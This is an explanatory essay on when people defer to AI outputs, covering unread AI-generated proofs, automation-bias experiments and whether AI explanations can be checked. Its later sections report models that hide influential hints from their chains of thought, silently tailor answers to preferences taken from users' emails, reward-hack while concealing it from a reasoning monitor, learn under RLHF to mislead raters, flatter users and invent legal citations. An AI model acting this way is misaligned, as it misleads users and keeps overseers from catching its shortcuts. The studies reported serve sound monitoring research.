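In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Henry Wilton cares about at least 13 of the problems and expects that it will take months to go through the proofs, check them and try to digest them. At first glance, the write-ups seemed to him to "vary wildly in quality". Melissa Lee of Monash University, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. He found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it straight in the bin.

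A specialist who needed two weeks for each paper would take about 16 years to read all 420. Mathematicians can share the work, but only people who know the area can referee a paper properly, and they have their own research to do. They also get less help than usual. The papers list only "OpenAI" as their author, so a reader who gets stuck has no named mathematician to write to, and only ten of the results came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts.

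In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), Benjamin Friedman objects that people counted the problems as "solved" on the day of the release, well before mathematicians could verify the solutions. A month earlier, after OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) described how mathematicians had begun to use Lean as a time-stamp, claiming a theorem before writing it up in a form that others can follow. In the past, an author who wanted credit for a proof generally had to make it readable enough to convince a referee, which also made it easier for others to check. An author who gets the credit first has less reason to make the proof readable.

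Whoever generates a proof can also reduce the work of checking it. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says that the company sometimes asked its model to expand or clarify part of a proof after experts had commented, to make the reasoning easier to verify. After the October release, OpenAI promised better exposition in future papers, more formalisations, and money for workshops on understanding major results. All of these would help, and formalisation probably most, because it replaces weeks of a specialist's reading with computing time and a much shorter check of what the code states.

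### Backlogs outside mathematics

When checking is slow, people can wait for the check or go ahead without it. In medicine they have to wait. Kapoor and colleagues discuss the claim that AI will rapidly cure nearly all diseases. They accept the usual reply, that AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks, and then ask whether drug testing itself could become faster and more efficient. Until it does, faster discovery mostly produces a longer list of untested drugs. Doctors do not defer to the system that proposed a drug, because regulators won't let them prescribe it on that basis.

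Volunteers who maintain free software have more choice. Suppose AI tools send one project 20 credible reports of security flaws a day, and the maintainers can confirm and fix five. After 30 days, 450 reports are waiting. A mathematician can usually leave a proof unread for a year without harm, but an attacker may find these flaws before the maintainers fix them. The maintainers could instead let an AI system write the fixes and accept them unread. If 1% of those fixes broke something, the project would have four or five new faults in place of 450 open flaws, which might be better, but the maintainers would be responsible for code that none of them had read.

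### Which of this deference is reasonable?

The firm that stopped reading its contracts at a 1% error rate acted reasonably, provided it had measured the rate and would bear the losses itself. Relying on a check that someone else has made is also reasonable. The October release includes a 199-page proof that the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which govern how the prime numbers are spaced, all lie outside a certain region. Leech and colleagues report that the Lean statement of this result is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard mathematics library, and that someone outside OpenAI has replicated the check. A number theorist can use the theorem without reading the proof, and reading it would add little certainty.

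Other cases look similar but involve a mistake. The most common mistake is probably treating the cost of checking as a reason to accept the output. The cost rule compares checking an output with accepting it, but a user can often choose not to use the output. Suppose some advice is worth £150 to the user if it is right and costs her £1,000 if it is wrong, and it is wrong 20% of the time. Acting on it unchecked loses her £80 on average (a gain of £120 less a loss of £200). If a check would cost £300, she should neither check the advice nor follow it.

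People can also underestimate the loss by ignoring other results that depend on an output. One error can ruin them all, as the sign error did to the two dependent papers. Suppose three more contracts copy a clause from the first, so that a mistake in it costs £4,000 instead of £1,000. At a 1% error rate, reading the first contract now saves £32 on average, slightly more than the £30 fee. Mathematicians with limited time could choose what to read in the same way. The release's proof about Hilbert's tenth problem, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, relies on two other new results in the release, so a reader deciding whether to trust it should look at those two first.

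A check may also be worth making even when no single user has a reason to pay for it. Suppose 100 firms use the same AI-written contract, and having it read would cost £30 and save each firm £8. Each firm is right not to pay for a check alone, but one check would save them £800 in total. The remedy is for the firms to share one check, much as a journal's readers do when it sends a paper to referees. A firm would be wrong, however, to assume that one of the other 99 must have read the contract.

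The error rate can go out of date. The firm knew that its new model made mistakes in 1% of contracts because someone had read enough of them. Once everyone stops reading them, an update could raise the rate to 5%, well above the break-even point, without the firm noticing until customers complained. Checking an occasional random sample would reveal the change at a small fraction of the cost of checking every contract.

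The rule also leaves out what a person learns by checking. A mathematician who works through a correct proof finds no error but may still benefit from understanding it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians could do many new things, some of them practical, with the ideas in the 372 results if they understood them.

The baker's decision to accept most of the forty pages is hard to justify by the cost of checking them. Suppose a bad purchase would cost him £40,000, and a statistician would charge £600 and have an even chance of spotting a serious mistake in the projections. Hiring her is worth the money if the chance of such a mistake is above 3%. Without a record of how the chatbot does on questions like his, he has no reason to think the chance is that low. He should compare her fee with the £40,000 he could lose, but it seems high because the forty pages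 cost him almost nothing.

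## What do experiments show about when people accept AI answers?

A careful user would weigh the cost of a check against the likely loss, as the contract firm did. Experiments show what people do when nobody requires them to make that comparison. Many researchers describe the results as automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. A high acceptance rate isn't enough to show this bias, because most of the accepted answers may be right. A useful experiment therefore counts both over-reliance (accepting a wrong answer) and under-reliance (rejecting a right one). It also matters whether participants could have spotted the errors, and what they stood to lose.

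### Puzzles with a rigged chatbot

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people seven puzzles from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. (The ball costs 5 cents.)

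In the first experiment, 121 participants worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot GPT-4o as often as they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the rest, each with a short explanation. People opened the chat on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they did, they submitted its answer 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% of the puzzles it got right and 31.5% of the puzzles it got wrong.

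Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, meaning that people adopt an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of using their own intuition or deliberation. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand part of a task to a tool such as a calculator and keep thinking about the rest. Their measure is broader than their definition, because it counts everyone who submitted the chatbot's wrong answer, including anyone who thought hard and made the same mistake. Assuming the chatbot affected accuracy only when people opened it, the 14-point fall in accuracy across all the puzzles amounts to about 27 points on the puzzles where they did. On that estimate, roughly two-thirds of those who followed a wrong answer would have got the puzzle wrong without the chatbot, because the wrong answers were tempting anyway.

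The remaining third gave up a right answer for a wrong one that they could have caught with a few seconds of arithmetic. But their answers earned them no money, so even a quick check wasn't worth the time. They also had little reason to expect such errors, since Shaw and Nave had to rig the chatbot to produce them. Even the rigged chatbot helped on average. People with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles, compared with 46% for people working alone. If people had treated its answers the same way at any error rate, it would have helped them as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time.

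Shaw and Nave then changed the conditions in two experiments with 485 and 450 participants. In one, they gave half the participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. In the other, they paid half of them 20 cents for each right answer, with an entry in a $20 lottery, and told them after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The table covers only puzzles where people opened the chat.

| Condition | Followed a right answer | Followed a wrong answer |
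|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| No pay or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Pay and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

The time limit made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to follow a wrong answer. With pay and feedback, people followed more of the chatbot's right answers and fewer of its wrong ones, though they still followed most of the wrong ones. They solved 64.2% of puzzles when they had no chatbot, but only 45.5% when they had one that was wrong. Shaw and Nave always combined pay with feedback, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

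Access to the chatbot also made people more confident. In the first experiment, their average confidence was 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, and it wasn't significantly lower among those who received more wrong answers from the chatbot.

### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to decline to answer a hard question. Across five experiments, 3,132 people each faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose such details because little online text mentions them and their language model nearly always got them wrong.

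In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could ask for AI advice declined 3%. The effect was much the same when the advice appeared on the screen unrequested. In another experiment, access to AI raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9, while the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%.

Some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining, so answering made sense only when they were more likely to be right than wrong. With these stakes, people with AI access in the second study were right 17% of the time but declined only 2% of the questions. In the next study, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded people of the stakes before every question. With the reminders, people declined more often, up from 2% to 8% among those with AI access and from 32% to 41% among those without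 it. The researchers had predicted that AI access would weaken the effect of money on declining, but found no sign of this.

Participants could not work out the colour of a uniform by reasoning, as they could the price of a ball, so they could detect an error only if they remembered the film. They may also have had good experiences with better systems. When the researchers tried three leading chatbots, all failed on the hardest question but often got the others right. Participants never received reliably correct advice, so these experiments measure over-reliance but not how much relying on a better source would have helped them.

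### Doctors with good and bad advice

Doctors have relevant training, so they have a better chance of noticing an error. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology each answered 16 exam-style questions. They first answered alone, then saw an answer with sources from a system called CORA and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

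In 171 cases, a physician started with a wrong answer and CORA gave the right one. The physicians adopted CORA's answer in 110 of these cases (64%). In another 48 cases, a physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. The physicians gave up their answer in 17 of these (35%). They were less likely to resist wrong advice when they thought a cited source supported it.

The physicians rejected 61 right answers and gave in to 17 wrong ones, so under-reliance caused more errors than over-reliance did. Based on these counts, CORA was right about 87.5% of the time, and the physicians would have scored higher by adopting every answer it gave. They would have scored higher still, about 94%, if they had switched only when they were wrong and CORA was right. No patient's treatment depended on these answers, and on a real ward some of the 17 mistakes might have mattered more than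 others.

A trial in Pakistan tested whether training protects doctors from errors in AI advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's advice and check it against conventional diagnostic resources. Half the physicians were offered unaltered advice, and the other half were offered advice with deliberate, clinically significant errors in three of the cases. About 70% of each group chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

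Physicians who received flawed AI advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received AI advice without the flaws. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases averaged about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it did not test whether flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

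The largest effect comes from an older study of mammograms by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. The researchers showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the product seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These gaps combine the help from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones, but the radiologists could see the images and were supposed to judge for themselves.

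Other medical results look much more reassuring. In a trial of AI-assisted pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) found that accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations, and that pathologists did worse because they adopted a wrong AI answer in 0.2%. Much of the contrast with the other studies may come from using different denominators. The dermatologists' 17 surrendered answers are 35% of the cases in which CORA could have misled them, but only 2.3% of all 736 decisions. A hospital needs the share of all decisions to estimate total harm, but measuring how well doctors guard against an AI system's errors requires the share of cases in which the system was wrong and the doctor would otherwise have been right.

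### People who reject good advice

Access to a better source doesn't guarantee better answers. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 physicians access to GPT-4 alongside their usual resources. These physicians did not score significantly higher on diagnostic reasoning than those with only the usual resources, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the latter group. Some physicians may have distrusted good advice and others may have asked poor questions, but the overall scores don't distinguish between these explanations. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials in which AI did help doctors, but doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

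Algorithm aversion is people's reluctance to use an algorithm, especially after seeing it make a mistake. Ortner observed it in rock–paper–scissors, where players often ignored good algorithmic advice, particularly if it had failed early. Players who saw the advice succeed early relied on it more. In *Knowing When to Pass*, participants bet on basketball games with their pay at stake. Advice from an AI system improved their performance, but they gave it less weight than they should have.

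Some evidence points to the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's judgement to a person's. Klingbeil, Grützner and Schreck (2024) found in *Trust and reliance on AI* that merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to over-rely on it, even when it contradicted the available information and their own assessment. An earlier outline of the project, *Overtrust in Algorithms* (2023), describes a game for real money. One player decides whether to hand money to a partner, who receives three times the amount and can keep it all or return half. Before deciding, the player sees the partner's past behaviour and a recommendation supposedly written by an expert or an AI. Players can't be certain what the partner will do, so the researchers proposed to measure over-trust by whether players follow advice that goes against their own intuition. This is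 a looser test than counting wrong answers, because counterintuitive advice is sometimes right. However, Klingbeil and colleagues found that following the advice often led to worse outcomes for other people as well as for the player.

According to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026), Gaube and colleagues gave readers advice written by people but labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice lowered the readers' accuracy under either label. The outline by Schreck and colleagues cites research showing that small changes in how an experimenter describes the human and the algorithm can reverse which one people prefer.

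Whether people see the mistakes explains much of the apparent conflict. In rock-paper-scissors, players learn within seconds that the advice was wrong. Participants in Shaw and Nave's first experiment didn't get their results after each puzzle, so a confident wrong answer looked like a right one. When Shaw and Nave provided both results and pay, people rejected wrong answers about twice as often. This explanation also fits the baker, who will see no result for years, but no single experiment has compared all these tasks with and without feedback.

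People can also over-rely and under-rely on the same system. The dermatologists rejected 36% of the right answers that could have helped them and accepted 35% of the wrong answers that could have hurt them. More trust would have reduced the first figure but raised the second, so they needed a better way to tell which answers were wrong. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) also found that both very high and very low trust led people to rely on AI inappropriately when they answered science questions and made medical diagnoses.

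### Why people accept the answer

An acceptance rate is not enough to tell why people accepted the answers. Karnatak and colleagues call deference *uninformed* when someone accepts an answer because doing so is easiest, and *informed* when reliable signs of the system's competence justify accepting it. Deference is *misinformed* when misleading signs make it seem justified. The ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammogram study encouraged misinformed deference, because a radiologist who judged the product by its record would have trusted it too much.

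Raising the stakes can help distinguish uninformed from misinformed deference. People who accept an answer to save effort have a reason to look harder once money depends on it, while people with misleading evidence may look harder and still accept it. Pay and feedback reduced how often people followed wrong answers from 80% to 58%, probably in part because some had been accepting answers to save effort. The feedback may also have corrected some people's mistaken belief that the chatbot was reliable.

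Other evidence supports the idea that people defer to save effort. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of AI in medical education, reports that users are more likely to defer when an answer is harder to check independently. Marcoccia and colleagues found that people asked for advice on an average of 4.5 out of six film questions when they could lose money, compared with 5.3 when they could not. Shaw and Nave found that people who enjoy effortful thinking, and those who scored higher on a short intelligence test, did better when the chatbot was wrong.

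In Shaw and Nave's experiment, time pressure barely changed how often people followed the chatbot's wrong answers, and it slightly reduced their use of the chat. It also made people worse at finding the right answer when they rejected the chatbot's. A correct chatbot was especially helpful to hurried participants. Those who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles on which it was right, while people with 30 seconds and no chatbot solved 32.6%.

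People seem more likely to accept an AI's answer when the system has been accurate before and when they doubt their own ability. Ortner's players responded to early successes, and trust in AI strongly predicted who accepted wrong answers from Shaw and Nave's chatbot. Inexperienced radiologists were more easily misled than very experienced ones. But beginners often have good reason to defer more than experts do. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, suggested diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, although biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

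The evidence is thinnest on whether fluent, confident wording makes people more likely to accept AI answers. Karnatak and colleagues cite research in which users treated such wording as a sign of credibility. But Shaw and Nave made all their chatbot's wrong answers sound confident, so their experiments can't show how users would have responded to hesitant ones. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that fluent language makes automation bias more likely, but says that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

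Outside the laboratory, one person's deference can have several causes. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a court sanctioned two lawyers who had filed a document citing cases that ChatGPT had invented. The lawyers could have looked the cases up, and their reputations were at stake, but they seem at first to have accepted the citations without checking. After someone questioned the citations, one lawyer asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it said they were. If he believed this, his deference had become misinformed. The case shows that high stakes don't always prevent over-reliance, but not how often lawyers make this mistake.

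### From the laboratory to ordinary work

To study how people react to wrong answers, experiments include many of them. The chatbot was wrong on half the puzzles in Shaw and Nave's experiments, and the advice was wrong on nearly all of Marcoccia and colleagues' film questions. These experiments estimate what happens when an AI system errs, so estimating the harm in ordinary use also requires knowing how often it errs. If Shaw and Nave's chatbot had been wrong on 2% of the puzzles and people had treated its answers the same way, they would have solved about 70% of the puzzles, compared with 46% on their own. This calculation ignores the possibility that people become less watchful as errors become rarer.

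The tasks also differ from ordinary work in that participants usually face a long run of similar questions, which may make them complacent, and rarely answer to anyone for the results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use written cases or structured tasks. A doctor in a live consultation can ask the patient another question or order a test, but has less time to study the AI's answer. Laboratory tasks may therefore exaggerate over-reliance in some settings and understate it in others.

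Surveys cover real work but rely on what people say about themselves. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) collected 936 examples of tasks that 319 knowledge workers had done with generative AI. Workers with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability to do the task reported more. The obstacles to critical thinking that workers named included lack of time and the difficulty of improving an AI's answer in an unfamiliar field. Many also said they spent less effort producing material and more checking it and fitting it together.

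Lee and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were right, so their survey can't distinguish over-reliance from justified deference. A worker who thinks less about a routine email that the AI nearly always gets right may be using her time well. The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people may trust the AI more on tasks that need little thought. The same problem affects *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in which people who said AI had reduced their patience with hard problems tended to score worse on reasoning questions. People who already found such problems difficult may have been more inclined to hand them to an AI. The correlation of −0.36 also accounts for only about 13% of the variation in scores.

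## Does reading or questioning the AI's explanation count as checking it?

Shaw and Nave's rigged chatbot attached a short explanation to every wrong answer, and most people who opened the chat submitted the wrong answer. A more careful user might study the explanation before deciding, or ask the chatbot whether it is sure. Whether either counts as checking depends mostly on what the user thinks the explanation is.

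### Arguments and reports

A reader can treat a written explanation as an argument, and ask whether the reasons support the conclusion, or as a report of what led the system to its answer. An explanation can give a sound argument for the answer even if it misreports how the system reached it.

Suppose someone asks a language model whether 391 is prime. The model answers that 391 is 400 − 9, or 20² − 3², which equals (20 − 3) × (20 + 3), or 17 × 23, so it isn't prime. The model may not have found the factors this way. They may have appeared in its training data, or the wording of the question may have hinted at the answer, and the model then added the algebra. A reader who multiplies 17 by 23 and gets 391 doesn't need to know which happened, because she is no longer relying on the model.

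Suppose a doctor asks an AI model whether a 79-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, who has fallen twice this year, should take a blood thinner, and mentions that he is inclined to prescribe one. The model agrees, and explains that the drug would lower her risk of a stroke, that this benefit grows with age, and that falls add less to the risk of serious bleeding than many doctors assume. The doctor can look up each statement and may find that all of them are true. But a case against the drug could also consist of true statements, for example that the risk of bleeding grows with age too. The recommendation depends on how much each consideration counts, and the explanation contains no calculation that he could redo.

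The doctor is therefore relying partly on the model's judgement, so it matters what that judgement was based on. The recommendation deserves some weight if it was based on the patient's details and the model has a good record in cases like hers. But if it was based on the doctor's remark about what he was inclined to do, the model has only repeated his opinion back to him. The model could give the same explanation, word for word, in both cases.

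The baker's forty pages contain both kinds of reasoning. He can check the loan repayments much as he would check that 17 × 23 is 391, which no missing fact could change. The advice to buy is more like the advice about the blood thinner, because one fact missing from the pages could reverse it.

### Does the written reasoning show what drove the answer?

Many current language models write out their reasoning before or alongside the answer, in what is called a chain of thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that this text lets the model do more computation, that the final answer is conditioned on it, and that it tends to improve accuracy. The chain of thought could therefore plausibly reveal what led to the answer.

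Researchers often test this by planting hints. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one of the options. When the hint changes the answer, they check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) applied this test and found, as Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me*, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so a longer explanation is not a sign that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer.

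Young ran a similar test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models' rates of acknowledging hints that had changed their answers ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Models acknowledged only about 54% of the sycophancy hints, which test whether a model goes along with the user's view, as the doctor's remark might. The rates also depend on how researchers classify the replies. When Young applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 points. Small differences between models are therefore hard to interpret, but the choice of method can't account for the 50-point range.

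Users may see even less than these figures suggest. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but in only 28.6% of their final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress it in the answer. It is also possible that final answers are short and leave out most of the thinking text. Either way, the doctor is less likely to see an acknowledgement if he reads only the answer. Lack and colleagues point out that chatbots often hide the chain of thought or show a summary written by a smaller model, so he might never see the passage that mentions his remark.

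#### When the hint is in your email

AI systems increasingly read their users' emails and files, where they can pick up preferences that users did not state in their questions. Gema, Rajani and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models for this in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), using questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's preference appeared either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool. It was also either summarised plainly or left for the model to infer from raw emails, notes or browsing history.

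Gema and colleagues set a stricter standard than a mention. They looked for a statement in the reasoning that the model intended to tailor its answer to the preference. A model can note that the user is a conservative and then argue the conservative side throughout, without ever recording a decision to do so. They calculated how often this happened silently as

$$\text{silent adoption} = \text{share of answers that follow the preference} \times (1 - \text{share of those that record the decision})$$

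If half the answers follow the user's preference and the reasoning records the decision to do so in 60% of those, then 20% of all the answers follow it without any record in the reasoning.

All 15 models recorded the decision less often when the preference came through a tool or when they had to infer it. Among answers that followed the preference, the share with a recorded decision was 8 to 77 percentage points lower for the tool than for the user's message, depending on the model. Silent adoption was also more common with the tool in every model. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed this difference by at most 7 points. Some answers probably matched the preference by coincidence, which would make silent adoption look more common than it was. The comparison between the message and the tool is more informative because both used identical text to state the preference.

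Suppose the baker connects the chatbot to his email, where he has been telling his sister for months how much he wants to own the building. He doesn't mention this when he asks for advice. In the experiment, models were least likely to record that they had tailored their answers when, as here, they had to infer the user's preference from information that came through a tool. The forty pages could lean towards buying because the baker wants to buy, and reading them closely wouldn't reveal that.

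#### A training run at Google

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the process that scored the model's work also had access to its reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a good score by a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while hacking-related terms in its reasoning became 61% less frequent, so someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking.

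The model left 11.2% of its shortcuts unmentioned at the start of the run and 36.4% by the end. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26%, as the signs in the solutions suggest, the number left unmentioned roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the scoring process no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change.

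Even so, the reasoning revealed nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts at the end of the run. Young cites researchers who argue that a chain of thought can be very useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete. A developer who finds a shortcut described in the chain of thought has good reason to investigate, but finding no such description is only weak evidence that the model took no shortcuts. Future models may also put less of their reasoning into words. In September 2026, Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* relayed a report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets the model work outside the usual step-by-step sequence.

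### How explanations affect their readers

An explanation can change what people believe whether or not it is accurate. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which people read a model's explanations and judged how likely its answers were to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, although the answers were no more accurate. People's estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence.

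Other experiments measured whether people accept the answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a large preregistered experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained an inconsistency, which suggests that at least some were reading it as an argument. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of helping people judge AI answers about a document. People who saw an AI explanation accepted more answers than people who had only the document. They trusted the explanation no more than the document, but they trusted the AI more.

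An explanation can improve people's results without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6% and did not measurably reduce how often people overrode wrong advice. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from wrong advice.

Suppose an explanation makes people 5 percentage points more likely to accept any answer to a yes/no question. If the system is right on 90 questions out of 100, people gain 4.5 right answers on average and lose 0.5. If it is right on only 40, they gain 2 and lose 3. In both cases the explanation makes people trust the system more without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so whether it helps depends entirely on how accurate the system already was.

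*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment with 400 participants that tested a standing disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. Each reduced over-reliance on the AI in at least some conditions, but they generally didn't make people better at choosing which answers to rely on.

#### When an explanation helps

Fok and Weld offer a simple account of these results in *In Search of Verifiability* (2024). They argue that an explanation helps someone make a better decision only to the extent that it lets her verify the answer. It doesn't have to describe how the system works. The factors 17 and 23 let her do this, but the explanation of the blood thinner mostly doesn't. Fok and Weld think most decisions are more like the blood thinner case, because no explanation would make the right answer easy to verify.

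Their test also explains why an explanation's usefulness doesn't depend on its being faithful. A completely accurate account of the computation behind the advice to buy the building would list billions of multiplications and bring the baker no closer to knowing whether to buy. A made-up explanation would help him more if it referred him to a public record of recent sales on his street and he looked them up.

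However, Shaw and Nave's puzzles showed that being able to verify an answer isn't enough. There is also evidence that explanations help with tasks harder than arithmetic. *Show me the evidence* (2026) cites research in which written explanations helped people detect untrustworthy news articles as accurately as professional journalists, though it also cites findings that AI-written explanations cause over-reliance.

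Karnatak and colleagues similarly distinguish between explaining an answer and giving users access to its basis. In their framework, users should be able to find out what evidence supports a particular claim, how strongly it does so, and which assumptions or omissions shaped the answer. The baker might read a fluent paragraph about rising rents and still not know whether the 4% figure came from his own town.

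#### Should chatbots stop giving reasons?

Lack and colleagues think that developers and educators should actively discourage people from asking models for the reasons behind their outputs. Their argument is conceptual, supported by other people's experiments. A chain of thought contains phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence", which make the system seem like something that thinks. On their account, this makes it seem like a candidate for deference, and people then defer if they also believe that it is cleverer or more objective than they are. Seeming to think isn't enough by itself, since people wouldn't trust just anyone to calculate a dose.

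They add that people who see a system reason well about one task may credit it with a general ability it lacks. In one study they discuss, some clinicians responded to explanations that contradicted known medical facts by saying "the model must know something I don't". Those clinicians knew enough to reject the explanations, but treated them as reports from a better-informed source.

Lack and colleagues would rather rely on evidence about performance. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher Alex London, who notes that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good trials have shown that the drugs are effective. A hospital can justify using an AI system in the same way. This is a strong reply to the view that a system must explain itself before people can reasonably rely on it.

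Users may still benefit from seeing the AI's reasons. No trial covers the baker's question, but the explanation is where he would notice that the model used the wrong rent. Experience also matters. Lack and colleagues cite dermatology experiments in which AI explanations increased automation bias among laypeople, while experienced physicians were better at resisting wrong advice. Hiding the reasons might protect laypeople, but it would also keep physicians from assessing them.

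### Training models to convince people

Readers are also at a disadvantage if training has rewarded explanations for sounding right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave evaluators a few minutes to judge models' answers to questions about long passages and to programming problems. After the models were trained this way, evaluators approved more of their answers, but the models were no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and about 18 for the programs.

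Those models were far weaker than current ones, and the evaluators were short of time, so the figures are weak evidence of how often today's chatbots mislead people. But training on people's ratings remained a problem. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made it flatter users, and partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Developers now also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, so persuading a human rater doesn't raise the score. This removes one incentive to mislead but doesn't make the explanations faithful, because the score depends only on the answer. Young reports that models in the 2025 Anthropic paper learned during reinforcement learning to exploit hints for a higher score, but mentioned the hints in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time.

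### Asking "are you sure?"

Asking a person whether she is sure can help, because she may check her notes or remember something she overlooked. A chatbot with a search tool may also look for new evidence. Without one, it learns nothing new from the question except that the user has doubts, and models differ greatly in how they respond to doubt. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average.

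Alnasser and colleagues put 210 questions to 14 models and challenged every answer. The challenges ranged from "I don't think that's quite right" to "That's completely false", and some attacked the model's evidence or its right to give advice. Across 32,340 replies, the models kept their original claim in 65%, softened it in 18%, dropped it in 15% and replaced it with a different claim in 1.5%.

The tone of a reply was little help in telling whether the model had changed its position. The models apologised to users, praised them or otherwise sided with them in 85% of replies. They apologised explicitly in a third of all replies, but kept the original claim in 59% of those. They apologised more when users challenged them more strongly. A user who reads "you're right, I apologise" may think the model has corrected an error when it is about to repeat the same answer.

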